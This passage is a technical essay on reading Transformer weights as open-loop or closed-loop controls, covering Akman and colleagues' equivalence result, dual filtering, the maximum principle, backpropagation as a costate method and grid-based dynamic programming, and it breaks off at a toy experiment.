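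Noise also makes $\gamma_t$ differ from $g_t$, because the substitution relied on $\boldsymbol\mu_1$ being a function of $\boldsymbol\mu_0$, and with random disturbances it no longer is. *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming* (2010) makes the general point that a fixed sequence of decisions then no longer leads to a single path of states. If the disturbance in the small network is equally likely to be +0.5 or −0.5, the plan (−1, −1) has an expected loss of 1.25. The policy still reaches 1, because its second control compensates for whichever disturbance occurred.

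No other plan would have an expected cost below 1.25. *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (2026) gives the general calculation for linear systems with a quadratic cost. The expected cost is the cost of the average state plus a term for the spread around it. Actions fixed in advance don't affect the spread, so the best plan is the one that best steers the average. In the small network, the disturbance adds 0.25 to the spread and the distance between the two inputs adds 1.

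The model of Akman and colleagues has no noise between layers, but some real training runs do. For example, *dropout* sets randomly chosen entries of the vectors to zero during training. The trained weights are still a fixed plan, but a feedback policy that could react to the random zeros might achieve a lower training loss, so the equivalence would no longer hold.

Letting each input have its own control creates a different kind of gap in loss. The rule $u_0 = -x_0/2$, $u_1 = -x_1$, applied to each number separately, gives the input 1 the controls (−0.5, −0.5) and the input 3 the controls (−1.5, −1.5). Both inputs reach 0, so the loss is 0. The feedback policy for the pair had the same information, since its state contains both numbers, but its loss was 1 because it had to give both inputs the same control.

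The gap of 1 arises because each of these layers only adds a constant, which can never bring two numbers closer together. Richer layers can, and where a single shared control brings every sample to its target, as in the theorem by Tabuada and Gharesifard, giving each sample its own control has no advantage on the training set. *Go with the Flow* reports a related result for neural ODEs, whose fixed weights limit the functions they can represent. It proves that its open-loop and closed-loop controllers both overcome this limit.

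The difference also matters for inputs outside the training set. A new input of 2.5 passes through the frozen network, receives −1 twice, and ends at 0.5. Under its own feedback it would receive −1.25 twice and end at 0. This comparison favors feedback, however, because the individual feedback rule already assumes that the correct answer is 0. Dynamic programming starts from the label, which a new prompt doesn't have. To tailor weights to each prompt, a designer has to use labelled examples to learn a rule for producing them, and that rule would have fixed parameters of its own.

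### How much of this is specific to Transformers?

Converting a policy to a plan is standard in deterministic control. DTU Compute's *Lecture 2 handout* (2025), from a course at the Technical University of Denmark, explains that if the environment is deterministic, the earlier actions already determine the state, so there is no advantage in delaying a choice. In *Lecture 3.2* of a course at the University of Freiburg, Boedecker and Diehl teach the same procedure that Akman and colleagues use, which is to compute the optimal feedback policy backwards, then simulate the system forwards from its given start and read off the actions.

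Chen applied the fact to neural networks in 2019 and traced it to a 1964 publication by Dreyfus. Chen wrote that in a deterministic system the optimal closed-loop and open-loop controls give "the same control law", and concluded that open-loop control is good enough for training. That wording is slightly too strong when several controls are optimal. One solver might return the plan (−1.5, −0.5) while another returns a policy whose actions are (−1, −1). The losses must be equal, but the controls are only certain to match if the designer takes the plan from the policy's actions.

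The closest predecessor is the 2018 paper by E and colleagues. They derived a feedback policy that takes the whole distribution of training examples as its input, and explained how to convert it into an open-loop solution by following that distribution through the network and recording the policy's output at each moment. They also observed that ordinary deep learning uses open-loop solutions, because the trained weights stay fixed during use, whatever the input. The core of Akman and colleagues' argument about Transformers is the same. In the first version of their paper, Akman and colleagues describe their equivalence properties as "novel", which is hard to accept for the conversion itself.

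The 2018 paper by E and colleagues studied residual networks in the limit of infinitely many thin layers, where each example moves independently of the others and only the shared weights connect them. Their derivation of the policy assumes that the cost-to-go is smooth. They point out that it often isn't, and handle those cases with a weaker notion of solution. Akman and colleagues instead work with a finite number of layers, where the backward equations involve no derivatives, so they need only continuity and compactness. They also include attention, which couples the tokens within a sequence.

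Because of attention, the state has to cover whole sequences rather than single tokens. Once the state is large enough to determine the next state, the substitution doesn't depend on anything else about Transformers. It worked in the two-input network, which has no attention, and it would work for any deterministic network with a fixed training set.

The conversion is not always this easy in problems about large populations. *Mean-field Markov decision processes with common noise and open-loop controls* (2019) compares open-loop controls for random systems with feedback policies that may also randomise. The two reach the same optimal value if the initial information is rich enough, but even then an optimal randomised feedback policy can exist when no optimal open-loop control does. The Transformer model avoids this difficulty because it has no noise, it applies a single definite control to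 every token, and compactness guarantees that an optimal sequence of weights exists.

### "Correct abstraction" and "theoretical tool"

Akman and colleagues conclude that, from the viewpoint of optimal control, initial-data-dependent open-loop policies are the "correct abstraction" of neural network weights. This accurately describes which information the weights depend on. Training computes the weights from a data set, and they then stay the same for every prompt. Calling them a pure open-loop plan would leave out their dependence on the training data, and calling them a feedback policy would wrongly imply that they respond to the state during use.

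The description fits good and bad training procedures equally well. A procedure that returned (0, 0) for every data set would also be an initial-data-dependent open-loop policy, with a loss of 5 on the pair (1, 3). Gradient descent fits it too, though its result usually depends on the random starting weights and the order of the examples as well as on the data. Optimality comes only from the particular functions $g_t$ derived from the backward equations.

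The paper presents the closed-loop policy as a theoretical tool, not something to build into a finished network, because calculating new weights at every layer would be inefficient and would conflict with the normal practice of fixing the weights after training. A more basic obstacle is that the policy takes the state of the entire training set as its argument. Using it to answer a prompt would mean sending all the training data through the layers alongside that prompt, and the resulting weights would be the same every time.

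The policy is no longer needed once it has produced the weights. In a small experiment that replaces the continuous sets with finite grids, the policy is a lookup table that lists an action for each state of the training set. The authors trace the path that starts from the training data, copy the actions along it, and use only those actions when they test the network on new examples.

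## Can the same network also be read as closed-loop?

The same network can also be read as closed-loop if "control" means the change that a layer makes to a token. The weights are the same for every prompt, but the change also depends on the token vectors that arrive at the layer, which are the current state. Under this definition, a layer with frozen weights is a feedback rule because it computes the control from the state.

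### Frozen weights as a feedback rule

In the simplest case, the state is a single number and each layer has one weight:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + w_t x_t.$$

With $w_t = -1$, the layer sends every input to 0, so it changes an input of 1 by −1 and an input of 3 by −3. The feedback rule $u = -x$, applied to the system $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t$, makes the same changes. The layer is open-loop if the control is $w_t$, which is −1 whatever the input, and closed-loop if the control is the product $w_t x_t$, which depends on the state.

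Two such layers with weights (−0.5, −1) reproduce the closed-loop rule from the first two-step example, $u_0 = -x_0/2$ and $u_1 = -x_1$. The state still ends at 0 if a disturbance adds 0.2 after the first layer, so frozen weights can correct a disturbance in the middle of a run. The same weights also bring both inputs, 1 and 3, to 0. The network in the previous section could not do this because its layers added the weight to the input instead of multiplying the two.

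A Transformer layer has the same structure. In the revised model of Akman and colleagues, the layer adds to token $i$ a vector $g_t^i$ that depends on the layer's weights and all the token vectors in the sequence. Once training has fixed the weights, this vector depends only on the token vectors, so the layer maps the tokens' states to changes in those states. In effect, each token has its own controller, which takes the states of all the tokens as input, and all the controllers have the same parameters.

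The rule inside a layer takes the token vectors of one prompt and returns changes to them. It differs from the feedback policy $\gamma_t$, which Akman and colleagues use to find the weights. The finished network does not use $\gamma_t$.

One objection to the closed-loop reading is that any system $x_{t+1} = f(x_t)$ can be rewritten as $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t$ with $u_t = f(x_t) - x_t$, so even a falling stone has a "feedback rule". The reading is less arbitrary for a Transformer because its residual connections carry each vector forward unchanged while a separate part of the layer computes what to add, much as an engineer would separate a system from its controller. Still, a developer chooses the weights, and the changes $u_t$ only result from that choice. If a control is the quantity that a designer chooses at each step, the weights fit the definition better.

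Feedback in this sense also doesn't guarantee stability. With $w_t = 1$, each layer doubles its input, so a disturbance of 0.2 grows to 0.4 in one layer. *Reachability and asymptotics of Gaussian Transformer dynamics* (2026) treats a Transformer's weights as time-varying controls and tracks how the spread of the token vectors changes with depth. In its experiments with prescribed attention matrices, the spread likewise grew without bound for some matrices but stayed bounded for others.

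### Neural networks as feedback controllers

Engineers who use neural networks to steer machines are used to fixed parameters with outputs that react. Han (2023), in *Initial Value Problem Enhanced Sampling for Closed-Loop Optimal Control Design*, writes such a controller as $u_{NN}(t, x; \theta)$. Training chooses the parameters $\theta$ once, and the output then varies with the time $t$ and the state $x$. One way to choose $\theta$ is to minimise the average cost over many starting states:

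$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^T L\big(t, x(t), u_{NN}(t,x(t);\theta)\big)\,dt + M(x(T))\right].$$

Apart from the running cost $L$, this closely resembles training a residual network. Han calls the result closed-loop because the control is $u_{NN}$, whereas Rodríguez Abella and colleagues call training a residual network an open-loop problem because they treat the weights as the control.

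An example from Han's talk shows both descriptions in one formula. The state is a number that moves at speed $u$, and the cost is the average of $u^2$ over the run plus the square of the final state. For a run of length 1, the open-loop optimum is the constant speed $-x_0/2$. The closed-loop optimum is

$$u = -\frac{1}{2-t}\,x.$$

From $x_0 = 1$, the state at time $t$ is $1 - t/2$, so the rule also gives a constant speed of −1/2. The rule's coefficient goes from −0.5 at the start to −1 at the end, the same values as the two weights above. The coefficient depends only on time, so a designer can compute and store it before the run, like an open-loop control. Multiplying it by the current state gives a feedback rule.

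A Transformer can be the controller in a closed loop. In *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers* (2026), the network receives a window of recent data about a system at each moment. Several Transformer blocks process the window in parallel, and a linear map turns their combined output into the next control. In *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?*, Goel and Bartlett constructed a Transformer that approximates the Kalman filter, the standard method for estimating a hidden state from noisy measurements. The approximation error stays bounded however long it runs. They also proved that controllers built on this Transformer perform almost as well as standard optimal ones. In these designs, the loop runs through an outside system, whose response to each control becomes part of the network's next input.

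### Weights on past tokens

In *Dual Filter*, Chang and Mehta (2025) treat positions in the text, rather than layers, as time steps. They also choose a different control, which at each step is the weight that one token receives in the prediction of the next token. They derive this control from a *duality*, an equivalence between estimating a hidden quantity and solving a control problem.

The simplest case has a hidden number $X$ with mean 0 and variance 1, and a measurement $Z$ equal to $X$ plus independent noise that also has variance 1. Suppose the estimate of $X$ is $-uZ$. The error is then $X + uZ$, which is $(1+u)X$ plus $u$ times the noise, so the mean squared error is

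$$(1+u)^2 + u^2.$$

This is also the cost of a control problem. A system starts at 1, the designer moves it by $u$, and the cost is the square of its final position plus the square of the move. The best move is $u = -1/2$, which makes the estimate $Z/2$.

An appendix to *A Unified Control Theory Derivation of Discrete-Time Linear Ensemble Kalman Filters* (2026) extends this calculation to a sequence of measurements in a linear system with Gaussian noise. The weights on the measurements become controls for an auxiliary system that runs backwards in time:

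$$y_t = A^\top y_{t+1} + H^\top u_t, \qquad u_t = -K_t^\top A^\top y_{t+1}.$$

Here the matrix $A$ moves the hidden state forward, the matrix $H$ turns it into a measurement, and $K_t$ is the Kalman gain. The formula for $u_t$ is a feedback rule because it uses the auxiliary state $y_{t+1}$. But neither $y_{t+1}$ nor $K_t$ depends on the measured values, so a designer can compute every weight before the first measurement arrives.

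Chang and Mehta extended the duality to *hidden Markov models*. In these models, an unseen state jumps between finitely many values with fixed probabilities, and each value produces tokens with fixed probabilities. The prediction has the form

$$\text{constant} - \sum_{t=1}^{T} U_{t-1}\cdot e(Z_t),$$

where $e(Z_t)$ is a vector that encodes the token at position $t$. The weight $U_{t-1}$ may depend on all the earlier tokens. Chang and Mehta proved that the mean squared error of such a prediction equals the cost of a control problem that runs backwards through the text. An optimal control for this problem uses the backward system's current state and the probabilities of the hidden states given the tokens so far. Those probabilities change with the text, so the control generally does too.

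This formula can't be used directly for prediction, because it requires the probabilities it is supposed to help compute. The *dual filter* gets around this by iteration. It starts with a rough guess of the probabilities at each position, based on the token there, and runs the backward system with those guesses. The resulting controls give new guesses. The correct probabilities are a *fixed point*, meaning that another round leaves them unchanged. Each round turns one list of vectors into another of the same size, as a Transformer layer does.

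Chang and Mehta derive an architecture similar to a Transformer's from the prediction problem that Transformers solve. They say they are not trying to model a Transformer, and they note that the matrix of transitions between hidden states has no counterpart in one.

Their experiments show how much the control depends on the text. They used a model with 384 hidden states and sequences of 256 tokens, sizes taken from nanoGPT, a small open-source language model. For each of three settings, they computed the controls for ten sequences:

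- When the hidden state quickly lost its dependence on the past, the controls were almost the same for all ten sequences, and only the most recent tokens had much weight.
- When the dependence lasted longer, the controls covered more of the text and varied more between sequences.
- When the hidden state moved deterministically, the controls dropped to zero after about six tokens, because those tokens had already revealed the state.

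Even on this reading, the control can be almost open-loop with respect to the text if the source of the text has a short memory.

Chang and Mehta also trained nanoGPT on sequences from hidden Markov models. It did about as well as the dual filter when only a few tokens were likely to come next, but worse in other cases, including on one of their main test models. So the similarity in architecture is not evidence that a trained Transformer carries out the dual filter's computation.

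*Transformer-like Inference from Optimal Control* (Kudre, Chang and Mehta, 2026) extends the approach to linear systems with Gaussian noise and compares the optimal control weights with a trained Transformer's attention weights. One expected difference is that the optimal weights in the linear Gaussian case are the same for every sequence, while attention weights normally change with the tokens. Chang and Mehta point out that attention acts as a linear predictor if its scores depend only on the distance between positions.

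### How the two uses of control differ

In *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?*, Akman, Feldman Starosta and colleagues (2026) reply that the two approaches use different classes of control. Chang and Mehta use control to describe inference over the full history, so their control is closed-loop, meaning that it depends on the context. Akman and colleagues use it to describe training on a distribution of data, which produces open-loop parameters that do not depend on the context. They add that standard Transformers work this way.

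| | Control as training | Dual filter |
|---|---|---|
| Step | Layer | Position in the text |
| Control | Weights of one layer | Weight of one token in the prediction |
| Cost | Training loss | Mean squared prediction error |
| Data used | Training set | Model of the source and the current text |
| Computed | Once, before use | Again for each text |

The reply is correct, and the two groups have little left to disagree about. Chang and Mehta also treat the query, key and value matrices as constant during use, while the attention weights computed from them vary. The dual filter has fixed parameters too, the probabilities that define the hidden Markov model. Both the Transformer and the dual filter use fixed parameters to compute quantities that depend on the current text.

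However, "closed-loop" can mean that a control depends on the context or that it uses feedback between layers, and a network could have either property without the other. In the dual filter, the weight on a token depends on the tokens before it in the text, whereas the feedback rule inside a Transformer layer depends on the vectors that the previous layer produced.

### Weights built from the prompt

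In *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* (2026), Giunti and Garavaglia go further and describe some of the quantities a Transformer computes from a prompt as weights. They divide its parameters into *static* ones, which training fixes, and *dynamic* ones, which the network generates from each prompt.

Attention is the main example. A layer scores the other tokens by multiplying a token's query by a matrix of their keys. That matrix serves as a weight matrix would in an ordinary network, but the layer has just computed it from the prompt. The values play the same role in the next step, when the layer averages them using the attention proportions. Giunti and Garavaglia also count the vector that a residual connection adds to a token as a dynamic parameter. The closed-loop reading treats this same vector as the control.

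The number of dynamic parameters, the keys and values, grows linearly with the length of the prompt, while the number of static ones, the trained weights, stays constant. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers and vectors of length 768, so each token produces 12 × 2 × 768 = 18,432 dynamic parameters. A prompt of 1,024 tokens, the longest the model accepts, produces about 19 million, compared with about 124 million trained weights.

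A second paper by the same researchers, *The Transformer Paradigm* (2026), argues that this amounts to a new principle of inference, in which a network first adapts its trained transformations to the prompt and then applies them. The paper acknowledges that the idea of one network producing weights for another is older than the Transformer, but claims that it is built into the Transformer's ordinary operation.

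The description is accurate, but it doesn't make the trained weights closed-loop. Giunti and Garavaglia prove that their version of the network computes the same function as the standard one, so the two versions differ in which quantities they call weights. One could similarly describe $x^2$ as an input $x$ multiplied by a weight $x$ that depends on the input. In the control model, keys and values are intermediate results within the dynamics, and the matrices that produce them are still the controls.

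Giunti and Garavaglia illustrate how sensitive Transformers are to prompts with a Turing test of GPT-4.5 by Jones and Bergen. Judges took the model for the human in 72.8% of 254 conversations when a 187-word prompt specified a personality and a writing style, and in 35.5% of 141 when a 21-word prompt only told it to convince the judge that it was human. Both readings predict that changing the prompt can make a large difference. A fixed function can give very different outputs for different inputs, so the result does not favour one choice of control over the other.

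### Feedback through generated text

When a language model writes text, each token it produces becomes part of its next input, which creates a second loop outside the layers. Each time step in this loop produces one token. The state is the text so far, the control is the next token, and the feedback policy is the network together with the method for selecting a token. The frozen weights are the parameters of that policy.

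How much this feedback matters depends on what besides the prompt can affect the text. If the program always selects the most probable token and no outside input is added, the prompt determines the whole continuation. Replaying the recorded tokens would then give the same text, for the same reason that a plan can replace a policy in any system without disturbances.

Programs often select each token at random from the most probable ones. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is". If the program selects "Paris", the next token may be a full stop. If it selects "a", the model has to continue differently, perhaps with "beautiful city". The model adapts to the selection, whereas a recorded continuation would not. It also adapts when a user replies or a search tool returns a result during a task. The weights stay the same, and the feedback comes from running the network again on the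 new text.

Feedback through generated text can also make errors worse. Han describes a similar problem in neural controllers that learn from examples of optimal runs. A controller can have a small error on its training and test data and still perform badly, because its mistakes take it to states that the examples don't cover. There it makes larger mistakes, and the errors compound. Language models face a version of this problem when they learn to predict the next token in existing texts but then have to continue their own.

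Han's remedy is to train the controller again on states that it reached itself. For the one-dimensional example above, he calculated the average extra cost compared with the optimal controller. Here $T$ is the length of the run, $N$ sets the number of training samples, and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the random error in the training data. Ordinary training on $NT$ samples gives an extra cost of

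$$\frac{T^2+1}{NT}\,\varepsilon^2,$$

which grows roughly in proportion to $T$ on long runs. With the remedy, the extra cost is at most $3\varepsilon^2/N$, whatever the length. These formulas apply to a simple linear system, so they don't predict how quickly errors build up in generated text.

### Networks whose weights respond to the input

Like the neural ODEs in *Go with the Flow*, *selective state-space models* compute their weights from the input. The best known is Mamba, as Rodríguez Abella and colleagues explain in their survey. These models read a text in order and keep a memory, which they update at each token. If $c_i$ is the memory after token $i$ and $z_i$ is the token's vector, one layer computes

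$$c_i = A(z_i)\,c_{i-1} + B(z_i)\,z_i,$$

and its output is $C(z_i)\,c_i$. The matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ are functions of the current token, and training sets the parameters of those functions.

Letting $A$ and $B$ depend on the input helps even when they are single numbers instead of matrices. Suppose the memory should hold the last input that wasn't 0. The model can set $A = 1$ and $B = 0$ when the input is 0, and $A = 0$ and $B = 1$ otherwise. The inputs 5, 0, 0, 2 then produce the memories 5, 5, 5, 2. No constant values of $A$ and $B$ can do this. Storing the 5 requires $B = 1$ and keeping it through the zeros requires $A = 1$, but then the last memory would be $5 + 2 = 7$.

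Rodríguez Abella and colleagues report that selective state-space models can perform about as well as Transformers, and that some versions need less computation to train. Some models combine the two. Jamba, for example, alternates state-space layers with attention layers.

Whether Mamba's weights are closed-loop again depends on what counts as a weight. The matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ depend on the input, so they are closed-loop if they are the controls. The parameters of the functions that produce them are frozen, so Akman and colleagues' argument about what information weights depend on would apply to those parameters.

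*Beyond Test-Time Training* (2026) puts an explicit control problem inside the network so that the model can plan before it predicts, particularly in mathematical problems. Its *Test-Time Control* layer treats the network's hidden vectors as the state of a system and plans a limited number of steps ahead during inference. The planning problem has linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, like Han's one-dimensional example, so a solver designed for the hardware can solve it fast enough. The layer also represents a value function, another name for the cost-to-go. The controls are the planned actions on the hidden vectors, and the layer computes them from the current state instead of reading them from storage.

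A designer could also leave the weights alone and correct the *activations*, the vectors that pass between layers. A monitor would measure the vectors at one layer, compare them with a target, and add a correction based on the difference. This would be feedback in the engineer's usual sense, with a separate controller acting on the network. In the earlier network that adds −1 at each of two layers, an input of 2.5 produces an output of 0.5. A monitor given the target 0 could measure the 0.5 and subtract it. For a real prompt the right answer is unknown, so the monitor would need some other target, such as a range of vectors the designer considers normal.

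In *test-time training*, the program trains further on the text it has received, then answers with the updated weights. If it updates the weights once per prompt and then holds them constant, they are open-loop in the broad sense because they depend only on the starting state, but they are no longer independent of the realised input. If it keeps updating them as new text arrives, they are closed-loop over the course of the text. Only the initial weights and the update rule, which the developer still fixes in advance, would fit Akman and colleagues' description.

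## Does ordinary training find optimal controls?

Ordinary training uses some of the methods of optimal control, but it is not guaranteed to find optimal controls. Gradient descent stops making progress wherever no small change to the weights lowers the loss, and such weights can be much worse than the best ones, even in a network with only two weights.

### Backpropagation as a control method

The network has two of the multiplying layers from the previous section, $x_{t+1} = x_t + w_t x_t$, so each layer multiplies its input by $1 + w_t$. The only training example has input 1 and target 4, and the loss is the squared error. Both weights must stay between −2 and 2. The weights (1, 1) are optimal because each layer doubles its input, which makes the output 4. Some other pairs, such as (2, 1/3), are also optimal.

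To improve a poor set of weights, the training program needs to know how the loss responds to each of them. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues derive the calculation in the way control theorists usually do, with Lagrange multipliers. One treats the states as free variables and adds the layer equations as constraints, each with its own multiplier $q_{t+1}$:

$$M(x_T) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} q_{t+1}\cdot\big(f(x_t,U_t)-x_{t+1}\big).$$

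Here $M$ is the loss and $f(x_t, U_t)$ is the output of layer $t$ with weights $U_t$. At an optimum inside the allowed range, the derivative of this expression with respect to each variable is zero.

- The derivatives with respect to the multipliers give back the layer equations, $x_{t+1} = f(x_t,U_t)$. Solving them is the forward pass.
- The derivatives with respect to the states give $q_T = \nabla M(x_T)$ and $q_t = \big(\tfrac{\partial f}{\partial x_t}\big)^{\!\top} q_{t+1}$. Solving these from the last layer to the first is the backward pass.
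- The derivative with respect to the weights is $\big(\tfrac{\partial f}{\partial U_t}\big)^{\!\top} q_{t+1}$. This is the gradient.

The multiplier $q_t$ is the *costate*, the sensitivity of the final loss to the state at layer $t$. (Many papers define it with the opposite sign.) States and costates depend on the weights in a complicated way, so nobody can solve all these equations at once for a real network. Gradient descent solves the forward and backward equations exactly for the current weights, then changes the weights slightly to bring the gradient closer to zero.

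Suppose the small network starts with the weights (0.5, 0). Its output is 1.5 and its loss is 6.25.

| $t$ | State $x_t$ | Costate $q_t$ | Gradient for $w_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −7.5 | −5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −5 | −7.5 |
| 2 (output) | 1.5 | −5 | |

The last costate is twice the error, 2(1.5 − 4) = −5. Each earlier costate is the next one multiplied by $1+w_t$, and the gradient with respect to $w_t$ is $q_{t+1}x_t$. One gradient descent step with a step size of 0.1 raises the weights to (1, 0.75). The output becomes 3.5 and the loss falls to 0.25.

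In a Transformer, the state contains all the token vectors of a sequence, so the backward pass also runs through attention. A token's costate includes contributions from every token that attended to it. Each training sequence has its own costates, but all sequences use the same weights, so the gradient is an average over the sequences.

The analysis can also start from the limit of infinitely many thin layers, where the states and costates follow differential equations. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues show that the forward Euler method, the simplest way to turn those equations back into layers, does not reproduce backpropagation. To recover it, the costate step must use the costate's value at the following layer.

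### The maximum principle

A zero gradient says only that small changes in the weights have no first-order effect. Pontryagin's *maximum principle* is a stronger condition, because it compares each layer's weights with every other allowed setting, however far away. It uses a function called the *Hamiltonian*:

$$H_t(U) = -\,q_{t+1}\cdot f(x_t,U) - L(U),$$

where $L$ is the running cost, such as a penalty on large weights. For a training set, one adds up the first term over all the examples. The principle states that if a sequence of weights is optimal, then the weights of every layer maximise that layer's Hamiltonian, with the states and costates held at their optimal values.

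The term $q_{t+1}\cdot f(x_t,U)$ is a linear forecast of how the layer's output will affect the loss. Maximising the Hamiltonian therefore picks the weights that would be best if the forecast stayed accurate however far the output moved from its current value.

For networks with separate layers, the principle needs an extra condition, which *An Optimal Control Approach to Deep Learning* examines in detail. From any state, the set of next states that the layer can produce must be convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Common layers satisfy this condition when split into steps that are linear in the weights and steps that have no weights. Attention can be split this way into a step that computes the queries, keys and values and a step that applies the softmax average. The condition fails if the weights can take only discrete values, such as −1 and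 1, and optimal weights may then violate the principle.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2017) point out in *Maximum Principle Based Algorithms for Deep Learning* that the maximum principle yields an open-loop control, whereas dynamic programming yields a feedback policy. Training that uses costates, including ordinary gradient descent, therefore searches directly for a fixed sequence of controls and never constructs the feedback policy $\gamma_t$ of Akman and colleagues.

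### Training by maximising the Hamiltonian

The principle suggests a training method called *successive approximations*. The program runs the forward pass and the backward pass, replaces each layer's weights with those that maximise its Hamiltonian, and repeats. Once the states and costates are known, each layer's maximisation is a separate problem, so the program can update all the layers in parallel. The method also needs no derivatives with respect to the weights. *An Optimal Control Approach to Deep Learning* uses this to train networks whose weights can only be −1 or 1, or only −1, 0 or 1, where a small gradient step would lead to a forbidden value. The networks performed competitively, and most weights were zero in the networks that allowed it.

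In its basic form, the method often diverges. In the small network, starting from weights (0.5, 0), both Hamiltonians increase with the weight, so the method sets both weights to their upper limit of 2. The forecast gives the right direction but too large a step, so the output becomes 9 and the loss rises from 6.25 to 25.

Li and colleagues fix this by subtracting a penalty when new weights would change the layer's output, or the costate it passes back, by too much. With a penalty coefficient of 0.5, the same first round moves the small network's weights to about (0.88, 0.55) and gives a loss of about 1.2. They prove that, in the continuous limit, a large enough coefficient makes the loss fall in every round, and that the weights approach solutions of an extended version of the maximum principle. This version is weaker than the original, so the theorem does not guarantee a global optimum.

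Li and colleagues prove that this method becomes exactly gradient descent with backpropagation if the program takes a small step up the gradient of the Hamiltonian instead of maximising it. Akman and colleagues describe the 2017 algorithm itself as coinciding with backpropagation, which is true only of this gradient-step version. Their conclusion that its controls are generally suboptimal is correct for both versions, because the underlying condition is necessary for optimality but not sufficient.

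Li and colleagues compared their method with three gradient methods. In one test, they trained a 20-layer network with five numbers per layer to learn the sine function. When all weights started at zero, the gradient methods tended to stall in a flat region. The curvature of the loss there showed that they were close to a *saddle point*, where the gradient is zero but the loss still decreases in some directions. The new method left this region quickly. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, it also made faster progress per iteration early in training, but each iteration took so much longer that the gradient methods were faster in running time.

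### Why these conditions do not prove optimality

At (2, 2), the small network's output is too high, so the basic method's next step moves both weights to the lower limit, (−2, −2). Each layer now multiplies its input by −1, so the output is 1 and the loss is 9. The method stays at this point because −2 maximises both Hamiltonians.

| Weights | Output | Loss | Gradient | Maximum principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
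| (1, 1) | 4 | 0 | 0 | Satisfied |
| (−2, −2) | 1 | 9 | 6 for each weight | Satisfied |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 16 | 0 | Satisfied |

At (−2, −2), lowering the weights would reduce the loss, but the limits prevent it. Every small change the limits allow increases the loss, so gradient descent would get stuck there too. Without the limits, gradient descent would continue to (−3, −3), which also produces 4. However, the existence proof by Akman and colleagues requires limits on the weights.

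The weights (−1, −1) are a saddle point regardless of the limits. Each layer outputs 0 whatever its input, so changing one weight alone leaves the network's output at 0. Each layer's Hamiltonian is therefore constant in that layer's weight, so every weight maximises it and the principle is satisfied trivially. *An Optimal Control Approach to Deep Learning* calls such problems *singular* and notes that they arise especially when there is no penalty on the weights.

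Adding the penalty $w_0^2 + w_1^2$ to the small network's loss removes the saddle at (−1, −1). The Hamiltonians there become $-w^2$, which is largest at 0, so the point no longer satisfies the principle. The penalty also moves the optimum to about (0.88, 0.88). But (−2, −2) still satisfies the principle, with a total cost of 17 against about 1.8 at the optimum.

E and colleagues studied when the optimum is the only solution to the conditions. They use a *mean-field* version of the principle, in which the weights must maximise the average Hamiltonian over a distribution of inputs and targets. A finite training set is a special case. They prove that the conditions have only one solution if the Hamiltonian is strongly concave in the weights (it curves downward everywhere by at least a fixed amount) and the network is shallow enough. That solution is the optimum, if an optimum exists.

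The penalised network has strongly concave Hamiltonians and still has at least two solutions, so the restriction on depth matters. E and colleagues interpret this restriction as low capacity, meaning that the layers together can move the states only a short way. They observe that the solution is then unique, "albeit with possibly high loss function values". Similarly, if the weights of the small network must stay between −0.1 and 0.1, the only solution is (0.1, 0.1), which gives an output of 1.21 and a squared error of about 7.8. The guarantee therefore covers low-capacity networks, which are not the ones developers want to train.

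Dynamic programming avoids this weakness. E and colleagues show that its continuous-time form, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, gives a condition for optimality that is both necessary and sufficient. But this equation must be solved over every possible distribution of inputs and targets. The maximum principle follows only the path that starts from the actual data, which makes it practical to compute, but it cannot rule out better solutions elsewhere.

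E and colleagues also show that for any stable solution of the conditions for the full distribution, the conditions for a large random training sample have a solution nearby with high probability. Neither solution has to be optimal, because the conditions are only necessary for optimality.

### Dynamic programming on a grid

Akman and colleagues want the global guarantee, so they turn the continuous problem into a finite one that dynamic programming can solve. If each weight in the small network could only be −2, 0 or 2, one could compare every pair of weights. The best output would be 3, from (0, 2) or (2, 0), with a loss of 1. Allowing −1 and 1 as well would add the pair (1, 1), which has a loss of 0. The search can't get stuck at (−2, −2), because it compares that pair with all the others.

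For a Transformer, the procedure is called *triple quantisation* and uses three grids. The first replaces the token states with a finite set of points, chosen so that every possible state lies within $1/n$ of one of them. The second does the same for the weights, with distance $1/m$. The third is for the empirical measures, and requires the mass on each point to be a multiple of $1/\ell$.

Their Algorithm 1 then works backwards from the last layer. For every combination of measures that the $K$ training sequences could have, it tries all the weights on the grid and stores the lowest attainable loss and the weights that achieve it. Finally, it runs forwards from the training data to get the fixed weights, as in the two-input network.

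A theorem guarantees that they are nearly optimal for the original problem. If $V$ is the training loss and $U^{(\ell,n,m)}$ are the weights that the algorithm finds, then

$$V\big(U^{(\ell,n,m)}\big) \le \min_U V(U) + \varepsilon_{\ell,n,m},$$

and the error $\varepsilon_{\ell,n,m}$ goes to zero as the grids become finer. The proof requires $\ell$ to grow with $n$ at a rate that depends on the dimension of the token vectors.

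The grid for measures matters less than this suggests, because the layers never split a token's mass of $1/N$. If $\ell$ is a multiple of $N$, every mass is already a multiple of $1/\ell$, so rounding the masses changes nothing. If all training sequences have the same length $N$, one could set $\ell = N$ and drop the condition on the growth of $\ell$.

The grid for states is a bigger problem, because rounding errors can grow from layer to layer. Its contribution to the error bound includes the term

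$$\frac{4}{n}\sqrt{\operatorname{diam}(S)^2+\lambda}\;\sum_{s=0}^{T} L_\Phi^{\,s},$$

where $L_\Phi$ limits how much one layer can magnify the distance between two measures. The proof's estimate of $L_\Phi$ is never below $2\sqrt2$, or about 2.8. For tokens between −1 and 1 with $\lambda$ just above 2, a 12-layer network has a bound of at least 3.9 million divided by $n$. To guarantee a loss within 0.01 of the optimum, $n$ would have to be about 400 million. The real error may be far smaller, but the theorem can't tell a designer how fine a practical grid must be.

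### The toy experiment

Akman and colleagues tested the algorithm on an artificial task, in which the network had to imitate a fixed function similar to attention. Given the vectors $x_1,\dots,x_N$, the function returns

$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \operatorname{softmax}_j\big(0.3\,x_i\cdot x_j\big)\,x_j .$$

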